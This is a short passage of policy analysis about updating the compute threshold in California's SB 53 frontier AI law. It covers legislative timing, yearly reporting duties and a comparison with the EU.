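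Updating the threshold would also be slow. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, signed that September and in force the following January. If lawmakers took up the department's first recommendations at the same speed, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. At the rate compute has been growing, a threshold that covered only the ten largest models when it was recommended would cover many more by then. The department could instead recommend a threshold that rises on a fixed schedule, which the legislature would have to approve only once. Lawmakers can also make a bill take effect immediately, but this needs a two-thirds majority.

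California's officials cannot change the threshold themselves, but they must report in writing every year on whether it is still right. The EU has no such deadline. If the officials recommend a change and the legislature does nothing, voters and companies will know that the legislature decided to keep the old threshold.
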